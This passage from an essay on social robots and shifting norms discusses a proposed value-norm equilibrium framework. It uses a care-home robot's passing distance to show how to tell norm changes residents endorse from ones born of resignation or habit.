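In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, a paper for the autonomous agents conference AAMAS 2026, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues propose a wider account of this mutual adjustment. They consider systems made up of people, organisations and the artificial agents that act for them. Such a system is in equilibrium when its members' values agree with the norms that govern them, including both an organisation's official rules and informal expectations.

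Suppose a care home gives delivery robots priority in its corridors, while residents value walking at their own pace. Norm revision or value reflection can remove the conflict. In norm revision, the home changes the rule. In value reflection, residents reconsider how much an unhurried walk matters to them, or realise for the first time that it matters a great deal.

To know when either is needed, the home would have to measure the misalignment. Counting how many residents step aside doesn't distinguish those who accept the rule from those who fear the consequences of breaking it. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest also looking at whether people contest a rule, whether they think it fair and how much it burdens them. They would combine such signs into indices for individuals and for groups, without letting the majority obscure a minority, and track the indices over time to see whether misalignment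 is growing, shrinking or oscillating.

They also propose two tipping points. At the first, values have shifted so far that the norm has to change, for instance when residents lose confidence that the home will keep them safe and start ignoring the rule. At the second, a norm has become so well established that it permanently changes people's values. A home that knew it was near the second point could ask residents whether they wanted that change.

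Timing also matters, because technology, norms and values change at different speeds. If norms lag behind a new technology, people stop trusting those norms, but if everything changes too fast, people can't coordinate. The two-speed model shows a simple version of the second problem. When a and b add up to more than 1, the robot and the community overshoot each other. If both equal 1, the robot moves to 100 centimetres just as the residents move to 40, and they keep swapping these distances forever.

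Ajmeri and colleagues propose a research agenda that has not been tested in the field. They give no formulas for the indices and no values for the tipping points, so a care home could not yet apply the theory. They openly aim to guide systems partly by influencing members' values, which raises the question of who does the guiding. Every row of the table above ends in agreement, so equilibrium alone is a poor goal. They add safeguards, such as making the process of reflection open to audit and protecting people's autonomy and the variety of their values. Whether the proposal is ethically acceptable depends mostly on these safeguards, but they are its least developed part.

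### Which changes people would stand by

Some shifts in norms are welcome. Residents may have asked the robot to stay a metre away because they feared that it would hit them. If it passes safely for six months and they then accept 80 centimetres, they have adjusted a norm that rested on a mistaken belief. The change would be unwanted influence if they accepted 80 centimetres because complaining never worked, because neighbours teased anyone who complained, or because they had forgotten that the robot could stay further away.

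A reasonable test is whether people would keep the new norm if they knew how it had come about and could freely reject it. The woman who decided to be nicer to Snackbot probably would, since she gave her own reason and seemed content with it. The man who waited for a frozen robot to hand over his cookie probably wouldn't. The viewers who became more tolerant of knocking over a computer had heard no argument for it, and many might go back to their first answer if they learned that the robot would never have knocked it over.

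A study looking for this difference must first establish that the robot caused the shift, for example by varying what the robot does. Suppose researchers randomly assign several care homes either a robot that passes residents at 60 centimetres or one that passes at 100. Before the robots arrive, residents in both groups ask for 100 centimetres on average. Six months later, residents who live with the closer robot ask for 75, and the others ask for 95. Subtracting the second group's 5-centimetre change from the first group's 25, as in the trial of vacuums, leaves 20 centimetres that are due to how closely the robot passes.

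The researchers then show residents in both groups how their answers have changed, tell them what the other group said, and let them try both distances. Residents answer again in private, knowing that the home will set the robot to the distance they choose. If the first group now asks for 90 centimetres and the second still asks for 95, the first group has reversed 15 centimetres of its 20-centimetre change and kept 5. It seems to endorse the 5 centimetres it kept, while most of the other 15 was probably due to resignation or habit.

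Asking residents about facts as well as norms would help, such as how likely they think the robot is to bump into someone. If a resident now accepts a shorter distance and also thinks the robot less dangerous, experience plausibly explains the change. If the resident still thinks the robot is dangerous but no longer asks for more room, the researchers should suspect that the resident has given up. A similar question would have shown whether Jackson and Williams's viewers had come to think the computers were worthless.

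Residents who have got used to poor treatment may still endorse it after careful discussion, and the researchers' presentation can also influence them. Some residents with dementia won't be able to compare their present view with an earlier one. For them, a record of what they wanted before the robot arrived may be the best evidence, although their needs may have changed since.

Designers can also keep a robot from following a norm that it is shifting. In the example that ended at 80 centimetres, suppose the robot adjusts its passing distance towards the 100 centimetres that residents asked for before it arrived, instead of towards their latest answers. Residents' answers still fall at first, to about 84, because the robot initially passes too close. They recover as the robot learns to keep further away, and both its distance and their answers end up at 100. But a fixed target also blocks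 changes that people would welcome. The care home could therefore update the target once or twice a year, using answers that residents give after a discussion like the one in the study.
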